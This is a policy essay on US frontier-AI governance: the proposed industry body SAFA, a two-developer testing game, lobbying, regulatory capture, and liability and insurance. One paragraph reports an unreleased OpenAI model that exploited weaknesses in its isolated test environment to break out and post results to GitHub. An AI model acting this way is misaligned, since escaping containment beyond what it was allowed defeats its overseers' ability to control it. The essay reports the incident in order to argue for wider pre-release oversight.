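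Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, made the idea famous in an essay on 14 July, *A Framework for Frontier AI and the Dawning of a New Age*. He proposed a standards body under federal oversight, funded mostly by the industry. Its board would include independent technical experts and representatives of open-source AI. The body would set benchmarks to decide which models count as frontier models, and test those models for dangerous abilities in areas such as cyberattacks and biology. It would also test whether AI agents try to deceive people or get around their safeguards.

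Developers would at first share models voluntarily, "up to 30 days before release". Kahn's summary says at least 30 days, which is a much stronger commitment, since Hassabis's wording would let a developer share its model only two days before launch. Once the tests had proved reliable, models would have to pass them before release in the United States. Hassabis also thought the body could coordinate a slowdown in development if the danger became serious enough. In Axios' *Google DeepMind's Demis Hassabis calls for U.S.-led global AI watchdog* (2026), he said he hoped to see it working "before year-end".

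The proposal had support from people who rarely agree. Satya Nadella of Microsoft backed it, and Sam Altman and Elon Musk called it thoughtful. David Sacks, who has generally opposed regulating technology, preferred it to direct government control. Axios' *AI godfathers converge on regulations* (2026) found that Altman, Hassabis and Anthropic's Dario Amodei wanted outside testing of frontier models before release and a body that could restrict access to the most dangerous ones.

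Days after the essay, Bloomberg reported that Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent had helped develop a similar plan, for a regulator that would report to the SEC. The report, carried by Claims Journal as *US Considers Creating Finra-Like Watchdog to Vet Top AI Models* (2026), cites unnamed sources and says Trump had not yet reviewed the plan. A White House official confirmed only that the administration was considering several proposals.

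The White House plan then stalled. According to Stan, a draft executive order failed to win enough support within the administration. *谷歌、OpenAI和Anthropic推进成立AI安全组织，最早今年年底启动* (李, 2026), a Chinese summary of The Information's reporting, adds public opposition from Mark Zuckerberg of Meta and Jensen Huang of Nvidia as a cause. The two accounts are compatible, and both rest on unnamed sources.

The White House reportedly told Google, OpenAI and Anthropic to agree on standards within the industry before the government became more involved. The companies were already holding discussions, which The Information's *Anthropic, OpenAI, Google Quietly Discussed an AI Safety Standards Body* dates to before 12 September, when Amodei publicly called for companies to coordinate on testing and auditing. The Straits Times' *OpenAI, Anthropic and Google are working to create an AI standards body* (2026) reported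 that OpenAI confirmed the joint work on the record on 15 September.

Nine days later, The Information's *Google, OpenAI and Anthropic AI Safety Group Takes Shape* (2026) reported that the body was provisionally named SAFA and, most importantly, that the companies would set it up without government oversight. They hoped to launch it by the end of 2026 or early in 2027. By early December there was no public sign that SAFA had launched, hired a chief executive or published a rule.

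### What SAFA would do

Almost everything known about SAFA's design comes from unnamed people who spoke to The Information, so the details could easily change. On their account, it would have four tasks:

- support testing by outsiders before a developer releases a model;
- set rules for how developers report safety and security incidents;
- spell out how developers should carry out the voluntary commitments they have already made;
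- certify independent auditors and the organisations they work for.

The third task could be useful because many of those commitments are vague. Three of the companies that made them would now be defining them in writing, though they could choose definitions that are easy to meet.

The working group had not decided whether SAFA should test models itself. The government already has a testing centre, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) in the Department of Commerce. Some members doubted that CAISI had the resources to keep up and wanted tests beyond those it runs, but how SAFA and CAISI would divide the work was still undecided. CAISI's director, Chris Fall, resigned in July after about three months, and the administration had replaced its original choice for the job because he had once worked for Anthropic.

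SAFA's relation to the Frontier Model Forum is also unsettled. Their work would overlap considerably, but SAFA is supposed to have more power to enforce its standards on companies and could take part in testing directly. One person who had worked on Forum matters was unimpressed, and told The Information that companies and policymakers sometimes respond to worries about risk by creating another organisation.

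The group had discussed possible leaders, including Condoleezza Rice, the former secretary of state, and Arati Prabhakar, who was President Biden's science adviser. Possible scientific advisers included Beth Barnes, the founder of METR, and Paul Christiano, who sits on the board of the OpenAI Foundation. The group had not yet approached some of these people. Barnes and Christiano would bring the expertise SAFA needs, but Christiano's seat at OpenAI would raise a question about independence. Barnes could also end up helping to write the standards for evaluators such as METR.

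### SAFA measured against the older schemes

SAFA begins with too few members. Three of the six companies that signed the September accord are not among SAFA's planners, and the working group did not expect Meta or many open-source developers to face evaluation in the first round. SAFA could later bring in a developer whose model reached its capability threshold, but without a law the developer could decline, and the companies SAFA most needs to influence are probably the least interested in joining. SAFA does avoid the chemical industry's adverse selection problem at first, because its three founders scored highest among the sixteen companies in the study of the 2023 White House commitments.

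It will also be hard to write rules that a company can fail. *The U.S. Is About to Design an AI Regulator* (Nguyen, Tabassi and Duffy, 2026), published by the Council on Foreign Relations, a think tank, warns that there is no settled science of testing frontier models. Models soon score near the top of each benchmark, and a result can be out of date as soon as the developer changes the model. The paper therefore recommends certifying a company's processes and its continuous monitoring instead of a model's score on a particular day.

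This is reasonable advice, but Responsible Care certified management practices too, and outside certification had no detectable effect on pollution. SAFA could lower that risk by requiring each process to achieve certain results. A rule that a developer must monitor its agents is easy to satisfy on paper, so SAFA could also require the developer to detect at least 95% of the break-in attempts that an auditor stages and to fix any serious gap within ten days. The auditor could then fail a developer that missed these targets. SAFA would have to revise the numbers often as models change.

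AI developers could learn most from how nuclear operators inspect one another. An engineer from Anthropic would probably notice a weak safeguard at OpenAI faster than a general auditor would. But nuclear operators mostly sold electricity in separate regions, so an inspector had little to gain from another operator's secrets, while a visiting AI engineer could learn secrets worth a great deal of money. Full-time SAFA staff who cannot return to a developer for a year or two would be safer but expensive.

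Hassabis's 30 days of inspection would come just before release, but some dangerous behaviour appears earlier. Kahn describes an unreleased OpenAI model that was told to post its results on GitHub, a code-sharing site, while working in a test environment cut off from the internet. It spent an hour finding and exploiting weaknesses in that environment until it could get out and post the results. OpenAI paused its use of the model and built new safeguards. An inspector who arrived a month before the public launch would have missed the incident. Thomas would therefore extend the rules to models that developers use only internally, and Nguyen and colleagues want evaluators guaranteed access to them.

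Nobody has said how SAFA could penalise a company that failed an audit. Without a law behind it, SAFA could withdraw a certificate, publish the failure or expel the member. It could also write damages into the membership contract, though competition law may limit how far rivals can go in punishing one another. Insurance is more promising. If insurers charged more to cover a developer without SAFA's approval, or refused to cover it, a failed audit would cost the developer money at once. This would work better on a smaller developer than on Google, which is rich enough to bear many losses itself.

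SAFA's most serious weakness is that it has no regulator behind it. INPO could turn to a regulator with the power to close a plant, but CAISI is not a regulator and can't block a model. The June export controls show that the US government can stop a release, but it lifted them after informal negotiations, and nothing links such action to a SAFA auditor's findings. The threat of government action works best when companies can predict what will trigger it. Currently, a developer might fail a SAFA audit and face no government response, or pass and still have its model blocked.

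AI developers also have less reason than nuclear operators to fear a rival's accident. A disaster caused by one company's model could bring harsh regulation on all of them, but a smaller failure might just send that company's customers to a competitor. Most households served by a nuclear plant could not switch suppliers.

### Would industry do it faster and better?

The best argument for an industry body is that government is slow and cannot pay enough to hire good AI engineers. Thomas puts the cost of one at roughly $1 million a year, more than Congress lets agencies pay. The Washington Examiner's *Trump's FINRA for AI sounds odd* (2026) supports the idea, arguing that frontier AI develops faster than federal rulemaking, though a year earlier the same publication had carried a case for abolishing FINRA and similar bodies as opaque and unaccountable.

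An industry body could also deal with a problem that no company can solve alone. An article in Lawfare, a website on law and national security, describes AI risk as a collective action problem. A shared rule would stop careful developers from losing ground to less careful rivals. Thomas adds that each rule burdens some companies more than others, so members will want the body to be strict with their rivals.

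These are good reasons to involve the industry's engineers and money, but weaker reasons to let the companies set the rules and decide who has broken them, because a body with an independent board can still employ excellent engineers. Self-policing may also be slower than promised, since the Forum's members took twenty months to agree on how to share information, which is a much easier subject than punishing one another.

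Critics expect such a body to be lenient or self-serving. Nader Henein of the research firm Gartner called self-regulation "not viable" because it would lead to conflicts of interest. Aidan Gomez, the head of the Canadian developer Cohere, accused the leading American companies of forming a "cartel" under the guise of safety. Gomez has his own interest as a competitor, but he accepts that AI needs guardrails and objects to who would write them. Yoshua Bengio, a pioneer of deep learning, understood the practical case for starting with voluntary rules, but wanted independent audits of compliance and a precise plan for making the rules compulsory.

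Nguyen and colleagues are more sympathetic to the idea but worry more about how it would be funded. They compare an industry-funded evaluator to the credit-rating agencies before the 2008 financial crisis. Bond issuers paid the agencies to rate their bonds, and the agencies gave top ratings to many mortgage investments that later failed. An agency that gave a client's bonds a low rating risked losing the client to a more generous competitor. AI auditors could face the same pressure if developers choose and pay them directly. SAFA's plan to certify auditors would not remove that pressure, because a qualified auditor can still want to keep a client.

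They propose splitting the work into three parts with separate funding. Neutral funders, excluding AI companies, would pay for writing the standards, and the companies would pay for shared testing tools. Institutions with a record of public service, such as the RAND Corporation on national security and the Center for Democracy & Technology on civil rights, would coordinate the evaluations. Multi-year agreements would tie each company's funding to access to its models, so that it could not quietly withdraw either after a bad result.

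They also warn that, unlike FINRA, an organisation that could examine every leading model before release would be one of the world's most valuable targets for spies, and some of its findings would be national secrets. They propose three levels of disclosure from the start: public ratings, confidential findings for the developer, and classified details of dangerous capabilities. They doubt that allies in Brussels, London, Seoul or Tokyo would accept standards from a body funded by American companies, so they would reserve seats for allied governments and public interest groups.

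SAFA as reported differs from this design on nearly every point, since three developers are planning the standards, the certification of auditors and possibly the tests. Separating these functions would take time and money, and it is unclear who would provide the neutral funding. But separating them would be easier before SAFA exists than after its founders have got used to running it.

### What only Congress can add

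In December 2026, Congress was discussing several proposals, including a draft SAFE AI Act, the MONITOR Act and a revised FRONTIER Act. To turn SAFA or a similar body into something like FINRA, a law would have to make membership compulsory, make the body's rules binding, and give a government agency the power to supervise it. Thomas would also exempt safety work from competition law. A law that only required developers to publish reports or submit to tests might be valuable, but SAFA membership would remain voluntary.

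Choosing a supervisor is difficult. The SEC knows how to oversee a self-regulator but not how to judge whether a model could help someone make a pathogen. Thomas would build the supervisor around CAISI's testing staff and keep it in the Department of Commerce, although that department traditionally promotes industry. He thinks formal independence matters less than it used to, because the president can now dismiss the heads of independent agencies at will. His plan relies on the self-regulator's own board for protection against political pressure. Only the board could remove its members, and independent members would outnumber industry members by two or three.

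Thomas also has a good answer to the worry that the industry would write one weak set of rules and stop. The supervisor could demand a rule on a given subject by a deadline, and impose its own if the industry's version was inadequate. The plan combines two existing powers: the energy regulator can order the body that oversees electricity grid reliability to propose a rule, and the SEC can rewrite FINRA's rules. The supervisor could also punish a developer directly, which would give the industry body a reason to act first.

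For funding, he proposes a small charge on companies that sell computing power, which they would pass on to everyone who uses it. This would weaken any single developer's hold over the budget. If three developers instead each paid $30 million towards a $90 million budget, any one of them could threaten to leave and withdraw a third of the money.

Deciding who has to join is harder. Thomas would start with developers of models trained on at least 10^26 calculations, and later replace this threshold with a capability test. A computing threshold is easy to apply, but it would miss a dangerous model trained efficiently enough to fall below it. He would give the supervisor control of the threshold, because existing members could otherwise set it to suit themselves.

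Some of this could begin without Congress. Thomas suggests that the president could use the Defense Production Act, a law that lets the government organise industry for national defence, to sponsor a voluntary agreement among developers and protect it from competition lawsuits. Federal agencies could then buy AI only from companies that met CAISI-approved standards. That would give SAFA a penalty it currently lacks, though a company that sells mainly to consumers could still ignore it.

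## Does public regulation make competition fairer?

A law would be harder for a developer to ignore than SAFA. Some developers argue that regulation would help both business and safety, because a rule that binds everyone stops careless companies from undercutting careful ones. Some competitors suspect that the largest developers want rules that smaller companies cannot afford to follow. Either group could be right about a particular law, depending on which companies it covers and how much compliance costs.

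### A game between two developers

Suppose two developers, Alder and Birch, must each decide whether to spend two months testing a new model for dangerous capabilities. If both test, each earns a profit of 6. If both skip the tests, accidents put customers off and each earns 4. If only one skips, it launches first and takes most of the market, earning 8 and leaving the other with 2. The table gives Alder's profit in each case.

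| Alder's choice | Birch tests | Birch skips |
|---|---|---|
| Test | 6 | 2 |
| Skip, with no penalty | 8 | 4 |
| Skip, with a penalty of 3 | 5 | 1 |

Without a penalty, Alder gains 2 by skipping testing, regardless of what Birch does. It earns 8 instead of 6 if Birch tests, and 4 instead of 2 if Birch skips. Birch faces the same choice, so both skip and earn 4, although both would have earned 6 by testing. Game theorists call this a prisoner's dilemma. A promise to test does not solve it, because each would still gain 2 by breaking the promise.

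Any penalty above 2 reverses the result. With a penalty of 3, Alder does worse by 1 if it skips testing, whatever Birch does, so it tests. Birch tests for the same reason. Neither incurs the penalty, and each earns 2 more than it would without the law. A developer can therefore sincerely want a law that restricts it, and lobbying for one is not in itself evidence of a hidden motive.

In the model, the authorities always catch a company that skips. If they caught only one in four, the penalty would have to exceed 8 to have the same effect.

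It also assumes that the law covers both companies. Suppose it covers Alder but not Birch, and the penalty is 3. Birch skips testing, while Alder tests because testing earns it 2 and skipping would earn it 1 after the penalty. Alder then earns half of what it would have earned with no law, so a law that covers only some companies can leave a company that tests worse off than no law would.

A foreign rival outside the law's reach is in the same position as the exempt Birch. This concern is an important part of Meta's case against government review of models before release. *How AI Companies Want to Be Governed* (Pielemeier, Kakkar and colleagues, 2026), which compares the policy statements of five developers, reports Meta's view that the United States could lose its lead if a release were delayed "even by a month". Anthropic would rather extend the rules abroad, and has suggested a treaty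 with China, modelled on the Cold War arms limits, to slow the use of AI to build better AI. Such a treaty would narrow the gap in coverage, but it would be much harder to achieve than a domestic law.

### When the same rule costs small companies more

The game also assumes that testing costs both companies the same share of their income. Suppose instead that Alder has revenue of $20 billion a year and Birch has $50 million, and that a new law requires each to employ compliance staff, hire an auditor and file reports. If compliance costs each company $5 million a year, Alder spends 0.025% of its revenue and Birch spends 10%, which would wipe out Birch's profit if its margin was 10%. Alder might support such a law even if it did nothing for safety, because Alder can easily afford the $5 million and the law could drive Birch out of the market.

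Real laws resemble this example to different degrees, depending on the duties they impose. Writing and updating a safety framework mostly takes staff time, and a small company can borrow from frameworks that others have published. Outside evaluations are harder to scale down for a small company, because testing a dangerous model takes about as long regardless of who built it.

Legislators can protect small companies by applying a law only above a certain size. Rijo (2026), in *Explaining frontier model*, sets out the thresholds in three laws:

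| Law | Computing power used in training | Annual revenue |
|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, models with "systemic risk" | More than 10^25 operations | No revenue test in this presumption |
| California's SB 53, "large frontier developers" | More than 10^26 operations | More than $500 million |
| New York's RAISE Act, as amended in March 2026 | More than 10^26 operations | More than $500 million |

If Birch used 3 × 10^25 operations to train its model, it would cross the EU's threshold but neither of the American ones. If it used 2 × 10^26, its low revenue would still keep it out of California's category of large developers. Birch would therefore avoid the 10% burden under the two state laws, while Alder would still pay its 0.025%. A company just above the revenue threshold would pay about 1%, which is unwelcome but unlikely to ruin it.

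These thresholds weaken the claim that current laws exist to keep start-ups out. By June 2025, the research group Epoch AI had counted only twelve developers with publicly disclosed models at or above the EU's lower threshold. The number has probably grown since, but most start-ups never train a model near that size.

An exemption also recreates the gap that hurt Alder in the game. If Birch can build a model as dangerous as Alder's, it can skip the tests and launch first. A computing threshold can miss an efficiently trained model, and a revenue threshold can miss a new company with rich investors, which may have a very capable model long before it has $500 million in sales. Legislators who set a high threshold are being fair to small companies but putting careful ones at some disadvantage.

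### How an industry captures its regulator

Economists have long suspected large companies of shaping rules for their own benefit, which they usually call regulatory capture. *Law Proofing the Future* (2026), a legal study, quotes the economist George Stigler's view that "as a rule, regulation is acquired by the industry". It describes AI as especially prone to capture because the technology changes quickly, companies know much more about it than officials do, and a few companies hold most of the resources.

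Regulatory capture can happen without anyone behaving badly. An official who has to write a rule on testing frontier models will naturally consult people who have tested some, and many of them work for developers. The resulting rule may suit those developers.

*A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence* (2025) gives regulatory capture as one reason not to have a central government regulator for AI. The concern is fair, but a private regulator is hardly safer, since the three developers planning SAFA don't need to capture a body they are founding themselves. The paper also observes that large technology companies have often used existing rules to their advantage instead of seeking new ones to shut out rivals.

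A captured regulator can set rules too strict for small rivals to bear, or it can be too lenient towards the large companies it supervises. Critics of AI regulation mostly warn about excessive strictness. In 2025 and 2026, there were more recorded examples of large companies seeking lenient rules, or no rules, than seeking strict ones.

### What developers spend on politics

Washington lobbyists received almost $130 million for AI-related work in 2025 (Bloomberg Government, *AI Companies Spend Record Amount on Lobbying*, 2026). Microsoft, Meta and Google spent the most, but spending by specialist AI companies is growing faster than it used to. OpenAI, Anthropic and Nvidia together spent about $7.5 million on federal lobbying in the third quarter of 2026, 61% more than a year earlier (POGO, *Boom in Major AI Company Spending on Lobbyists*). Meta alone spent $5.9 million in the same quarter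 (Gold, *Meta tops Big Tech lobbying as AI labs talk antitrust*, 2026).

These totals measure how much companies care about policy, but not which policies they want. A company that lobbies for a strict safety law may report the same amount as one that lobbies against it. Anthropic's lobbyists, for example, worked on export controls, cybersecurity and AI safety standards, according to Axios' *Anthropic ramps up lobbying spending amid AI policy fights* (2026). A company could ask for more or less regulation on each of these subjects.

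Much of the campaign spending of 2026 went through super PACs, committees that may raise and spend unlimited sums on elections as long as they do not coordinate with candidates. *AI super PACs’ biggest general election bet lost in South Carolina* (Stan, 2026) reports that AI super PACs spent $79 million across 68 congressional seats. They were divided into two rival networks, so Brendan Steinhauser, who runs the advocacy group Alliance for Secure AI Action, was exaggerating when he told POGO that "all of the money is on the side of no regulation, no accountability".

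Leading the Future wants light regulation and a single national rulebook that overrides state laws. The venture capitalists Marc Andreessen and Ben Horowitz gave it $25 million each, and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, and his wife, Anna, are also among its largest donors. Public First wants stronger safeguards and has significant backing from Anthropic. In *AI Tried to Buy the Midterms*, Sledge (2026) reports that Dario Amodei gave Public First $1 million. Anthropic also gave millions to an associated non-profit, on condition that none of the money be spent on elections.

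The networks fought hardest over Alex Bores, a co-author of New York's AI safety law, the RAISE Act, who ran for Congress in a Democratic primary in June. Leading the Future spent more than $8.1 million against him, and Public First spent about $15 million supporting him. Bores lost, but the winner, Micah Lasher, had also campaigned on AI safety. Leading the Future may still have gained from the race, because other legislators now know that sponsoring an AI bill can draw millions of dollars in spending against them.

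The November elections went badly for both networks. Most of the Republicans they backed in the closest races lost, including Darline Graham, a Senate candidate in South Carolina on whom groups linked to Leading the Future had spent $4.8 million. White (2026) similarly concluded in *How crypto and AI lost the midterms* that most of the two industries' combined spending in races where it could have made a difference went to losing candidates. Sam Altman had said in October that AI money in politics was clearly not working.

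The companies may still have influence despite failing at the polls. Sledge calculated shortly before the election that only 5% of the networks' direct spending had gone to contested general election races, so they had barely tried to decide who controls Congress. Lobbyists can also achieve a lot while a bill is being drafted, when few voters are watching and a single adjective may matter more than a seat in Congress.

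### What companies support in principle and in practice

Most of the five developers whose statements Pielemeier and colleagues compared support some form of public oversight. Those statements are more revealing when compared with what the companies or their leaders did when a particular proposal was under consideration.

| Company | Public position | Conduct on a particular proposal |
|---|---|---|
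| Anthropic | A federal agency with power to block dangerous models | Circulated a draft bill in which that power is narrow |
| OpenAI | State laws as a route to a national standard | Its president funds a network that wants to override state laws |
| Google | An industry-funded body under government supervision | At odds with Anthropic over a Massachusetts safety bill |
| Microsoft | Licences for advanced models and the data centres that train them (2023) | Opposed broad limits on models that anyone can download |
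| Meta | No review before release | Its chief executive objected to the planned federal regulator |

Anthropic's case is the most instructive because the company has asked for regulation more insistently than the others. Its published framework calls for an agency that could block a model posing "a significant risk of catastrophic harm". In October, Politico obtained a draft bill that Anthropic had been showing to members of Congress. According to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Quietly Pitches Congress a Draft AI Safety Bill, Politico Reports* (2026), the bill would let the government block a model only if it posed a foreseeable and imminent risk of more than $1 billion in damage, or of killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people. The danger would also have to come from a biological weapon, a cyberattack or a model escaping its developer's control.

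The word "imminent" matters a lot. Suppose officials believed a model had a 5% chance of helping someone cause a mass poisoning within two years. Most people would call that a significant risk, but a company's lawyers could argue persuasively that it was not imminent. Hashim (2026) argued in *Anthropic’s weak AI bill undermines its ‘safety first’ approach* that the draft was much weaker than the FRONTIER Act and might make it legally harder than it is today to stop a dangerous release. He thought Anthropic's business interests had outweighed its concern for safety.

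Anthony Cimino, the head of Anthropic's federal affairs team, replied that the draft put existing ideas into legislative language and left out some things the company would like to see in law. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Does Not Understand Why Its Draft Bill Was Unacceptable and Troubling*, accepted that a draft need not contain everything its author wants, but thought this one was a bad starting point for negotiation. Anthropic then said it would revise the bill (Stanciuc, 2026, *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash*). Even the leaked version would have required registered evaluators to report an imminent danger to the Department of Commerce within 72 hours, which is more than Meta has proposed. But Anthropic asked for less in private than it had in public, and agreed to change the draft only after outsiders had read it.

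OpenAI's position is less clear. Its chief strategist, Chris Lehane, describes the company's approach as "reverse federalism", in which state laws gradually build up to a national standard. Meanwhile, Stan (2026) points out in *AI lobbying is not about the rules. It is about the venue* that OpenAI's president, Brockman, is helping to fund a campaign to override those laws. Brockman gave as an individual, and an executive may disagree with company policy. But state legislators still have good reason to wonder whether OpenAI supports their laws.

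Leading developers also disagree with one another. The Information's *Anthropic Splits From Google, OpenAI Over State AI Safety Bill* reports that they are divided over a Massachusetts Senate proposal that would require large developers to hire independent evaluators every four months to assess catastrophic risks. This counts against the idea that they form a single cartel that writes rules for everyone else. Of the positions in the table, Microsoft's licensing plan comes closest to a barrier against newcomers, since a company without a licence could not release its model. But the plan dates from 2023, before many of today's proposals existed.

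### The case against a new regulator

Mark Zuckerberg's objections to the planned federal regulator may have been milder than some headlines implied. According to The News International's *Zuckerberg secretly pushed back on Trump's AI regulator plan* (2026), which relays a Business Insider report, Trump called Zuckerberg in August, and Zuckerberg did not ask him to abandon the plan but wanted appointees who shared the president's light-touch approach. If the report is right, Zuckerberg was trying to influence a regulator before it existed, which is closer to regulatory capture than open opposition would have been.

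Duprey (2026) reported in *Gang of 3* that Zuckerberg, Jensen Huang of Nvidia and Elon Musk each called the White House in September, and that the proposal then quietly disappeared. Musk had called Hassabis's very similar idea thoughtful only two months earlier. The calls may not have been decisive, because the proposal had also struggled to win support within the administration.

The opponents have a reasonable case. Officials can overreact, as Anthropic and OpenAI thought they did in June. A regulator can also favour the companies whose ideas shaped it, and the plan resembled proposals from Google, so Meta and Nvidia could fairly worry about being regulated under a competitor's design. They also have commercial reasons to object. Nvidia, for example, sells chips to developers of every size, so it benefits when more companies train more models with fewer delays.

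Meta's conduct suggests that it dislikes being forced to adopt safeguards more than it dislikes the safeguards themselves. Zuckerberg's policy essay *The Future Is for Everyone* does not mention external audits, according to Pielemeier and colleagues, yet the September 2026 accord he drafted requires one. In terms of the game, Meta has agreed to test but opposes the penalty, so its careful competitors have to rely on its word.

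### One national rule or many state rules?

Many technology companies would accept a federal law if it replaced state laws (preemption). Broadband Breakfast's *Tech Trade Group CCIA Makes the Case for One AI Rulebook* (2026) describes Matt Schruers of the Computer & Communications Industry Association as leading the industry's side, after technology companies lost earlier fights over preemption in the Senate and in Connecticut. The ICC makes a similar argument internationally, warning that fragmented rules duplicate one another.

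Fixed costs give this argument some force. If ten states each required a different report costing $500,000, a company the size of Birch would spend $5 million, or 10% of its revenue. A single national report at the same price would cost it 1%. Alder would save the same amount but would barely notice it, so a small company covered by the law would benefit most from a single rule. For now, the problem is smaller than in this example because California and New York use the same thresholds and exempt companies of Birch's size. It would grow if more states followed Massachusetts in proposing their own duties.

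The content of the national rule matters more than the number of rules. Congress could set a minimum standard that states may exceed, or it could bar states from going further. A bipartisan draft from June would have overridden state laws for three years, and a safety group complained that it did too little about the dangers of advanced AI (Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026)). Anthropic says Congress should override state laws only if the federal law is at least as strong as the company's own proposals. This condition is sensible because a weak federal law that overrode state laws would remove the penalty and return Alder and Birch to a market where skipping is profitable.

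### Open models, start-ups and the public

Developers of open-weight models, which anyone can download and run, object that the same rule can affect them very differently from a company that keeps its model on its own servers. That company can watch for misuse and switch the model off. An open-weight developer can do neither once people have downloaded copies, so a duty to monitor every user would effectively ban open-weight releases, while only adding to the other company's expenses. *Nvidia, Microsoft urge US to avoid broad restrictions on open AI models* (Miller, 2026) reports that in July, Nvidia, Microsoft and Meta joined more than 20 technology companies in urging the US government not to restrict such models broadly. Start-ups also have a stake, because many build products on open models that they could never afford to train. Critics of SAFA similarly expect it to become a barrier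 to entry for open-model developers with little say in its standards, according to 李.

The objection is a good argument against rules that prescribe a single method, but it does not justify an exemption. Nobody can recall an open-weight model after its release, which is a reason to test it more beforehand. Legislators could set the same limit on danger for every company and let each choose how to meet it. A closed developer might rely on monitoring, while an open one might remove dangerous material from its training data.

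Public-interest critics object instead that a debate about fairness between companies can leave out everyone else. Pielemeier and colleagues want rules grounded in human rights that settle who is responsible and who is liable when something goes wrong, and they find the companies' proposals unclear on this. The two-company game also leaves out everyone else, because it counts only profits. Alder and Birch could compete on equal terms under a testing rule too weak to protect anyone.

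Shared funding for testing could make it easier to protect small companies while still covering every dangerous model. OpenAI has proposed making CAISI the government's central testing body. If CAISI tested both companies' models at $5 million each and recovered the money through a charge of 0.05% of revenue, Alder would pay $10 million and Birch $25,000. Birch would face the same test as Alder without needing an exemption. Because the largest developers would pay nearly the whole bill, their response to such a charge would be good evidence of whether they want the same rules for everyone or want to reduce competition.

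## Does taking part in governance lower a company's legal risk?

Taking part in governance can lower a company's legal risk, because courts and regulators may be more lenient towards a developer that follows recognised safety practices. However, participants also make public promises, record their concerns and talk to competitors, and each of these can lead to a lawsuit.

### Industry practice as evidence of reasonable care

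In a negligence case, the injured person has to show that the company failed to take reasonable care and that this failure caused the harm. There is very little case law on negligence by frontier developers, so lawyers have to reason from cases in older industries.

One test of care comes from a 1947 case about a drifting barge. The American judge Learned Hand suggested that a company is careless if it skips a precaution that costs less than the harm it would prevent, multiplied by the probability of that harm. Suppose that properly isolating a test environment costs a developer $4 million and cuts the chance of a $500 million break-in from 3% to 1%. The precaution prevents an expected loss of $10 million, so a developer that skipped it would probably look careless.

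Courts rarely have such exact figures, so they also look at what similar companies do. A developer that tested its model as the Frontier Model Forum recommends can argue that it did what careful companies do. One that ignored that advice might have to explain why, even if it was not a member, because the guidance is public.

Common practice is only evidence, though, and a whole industry can fall short. In March 1928 a storm off the New Jersey coast sank two coal barges. The tugs towing them, including the T.J. Hooper, had no working radios, so their crews missed the forecasts that would have sent them to shelter. Few tug owners supplied radios at the time, but in 1932 Hand's court still held these tugs' owners liable, reasoning that a whole trade "may have unduly lagged" in adopting new devices.

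The T.J. Hooper rule limits what AI developers can gain from writing their own guidance. If all six members of the Forum ran the same weak test, a jury could still find them all negligent. Guidance that outsiders helped to write should carry more weight.

Membership can also raise the standard a company has to meet. A company that receives a warning through the Forum's information-sharing agreement and does nothing can no longer argue that it could not have known of the danger. The body that writes the guidance may face legal risk too. In 2000 an appeals court in Washington State upheld a ruling that a swimming-pool association was liable to a man injured while diving from a board that met the association's standard. Courts elsewhere have rejected similar claims, so the risk to the Forum and SAFA is hard to estimate.

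### The EU's code of practice

The EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI offers firmer protection because it is tied to a particular law, the AI Act. The Act requires developers of general-purpose models to document them and have a copyright policy, and developers of the most capable models must also assess and reduce serious risks. The code sets out practical steps for meeting these duties, in chapters on transparency, copyright, and safety and security.

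Signing is voluntary, but a company that follows the code can use it to show that it is obeying the Act. Bertuzzi (2025), in *AI developers see EU code of practice confirmed, initial signatories released*, reported that signatories could expect less scrutiny and smaller fines. A company that does not sign must persuade officials that its own method is good enough, which will probably take longer and cost more in legal fees.

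The first 26 signatories of the EU's General-Purpose AI Code of Practice included Amazon, Google, Microsoft, OpenAI and the French developer Mistral, according to Euronews' *Some 26 tech companies sign up to EU Commission's AI Code* (2025). Anthropic also signed. xAI signed only the safety and security chapter, according to Wharton's *Developments in Accountable AI*, so it has to prove by other means that it meets the transparency and copyright rules. Alibaba, Baidu and DeepSeek had not signed by January 2026, according to *General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* on Kris Yotam's wiki.

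Meta refused to sign the code. Its chief global affairs officer, Joel Kaplan, cited legal uncertainties and argued that the code's measures "go far beyond the scope of the AI Act" (ITPro's *The second enforcement deadline for the EU AI Act is approaching*). A company that believes this has a reason not to sign, since signing would give officials more to check, but Meta still has to obey the Act itself.

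The protection has mattered more since 2 August 2026, when the European Commission's AI Office gained the power to enforce these rules. The office can demand documents, examine models and order changes, according to WSGR Data Advisor's *EU AI Act Enforcement Phase Begins* (2026). It can also fine a developer up to €15 million or 3% of its worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher, so a developer with a turnover of €40 billion could face a fine of up to €1.2 billion. No developer of a general-purpose model appears to have been fined by early December 2026, so the value of signing is still largely untested.

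The code offers little protection against private lawsuits. A new EU directive on product liability covers software, including AI, and is due to apply to products put on the market after 9 December 2026. Under the directive, a producer can be liable for a defective product however careful it was. Following the code might help a developer argue that its model was not defective, but would not be a defence by itself.

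### Safe harbours in American states

A safe harbour is a rule that protects a company that meets set conditions from some kinds of liability. Ohio created one for cybersecurity in 2018. The law gives a company that follows a recognised security framework a defence if victims of a data breach sue it for careless security.

Some states have copied parts of this idea for AI. Texas's AI law, in force since January 2026, protects a company that discovers its own violation through testing, or through an internal review if the company substantially follows a recognised framework such as NIST's. This sensibly rewards companies for looking for problems, but it applies only when the state sues under that law, so it would not stop an injured Texan from suing for negligence.

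A 2025 California bill, SB 813, would have gone much further. Private bodies would have certified AI developers, and certification would have helped developers defend against lawsuits over injury or property damage. The bill did not become law that year. *A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence* centres on a similar bargain, in which certified developers would gain protection from lawsuits over their customers' misuse of a model.

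The argument for such laws is that companies invest more readily in safety when they know what they will get in return. But if the certifying body set a weak standard, a safe harbour could stop courts from finding that the whole industry had lagged behind, as the T.J. Hooper case allows, and victims would bear the loss. A good compromise would be to presume that a certified developer took reasonable care but let the victim prove otherwise.

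### What insurers can and cannot cover

Insurance can reward precautions sooner than a court can, because an insurer sets its terms before anything goes wrong. It can ask for an outside audit and charge less if the result is good. If the audited safeguards cut the yearly chance of a $50 million claim from 4% to 3%, the insurer saves $500,000 a year on average and can pass some of that on to the developer as a lower premium. But no insurer appears to have publicly offered a discount for joining the Forum or signing the September 2026 accord.

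Some insurers are also ceasing to cover the risk. Verisk, which drafts standard policy wording for American insurers, introduced optional clauses in January 2026 that exclude generative AI from general liability cover. A developer whose insurer uses these clauses will have to buy separate cover or go without it.

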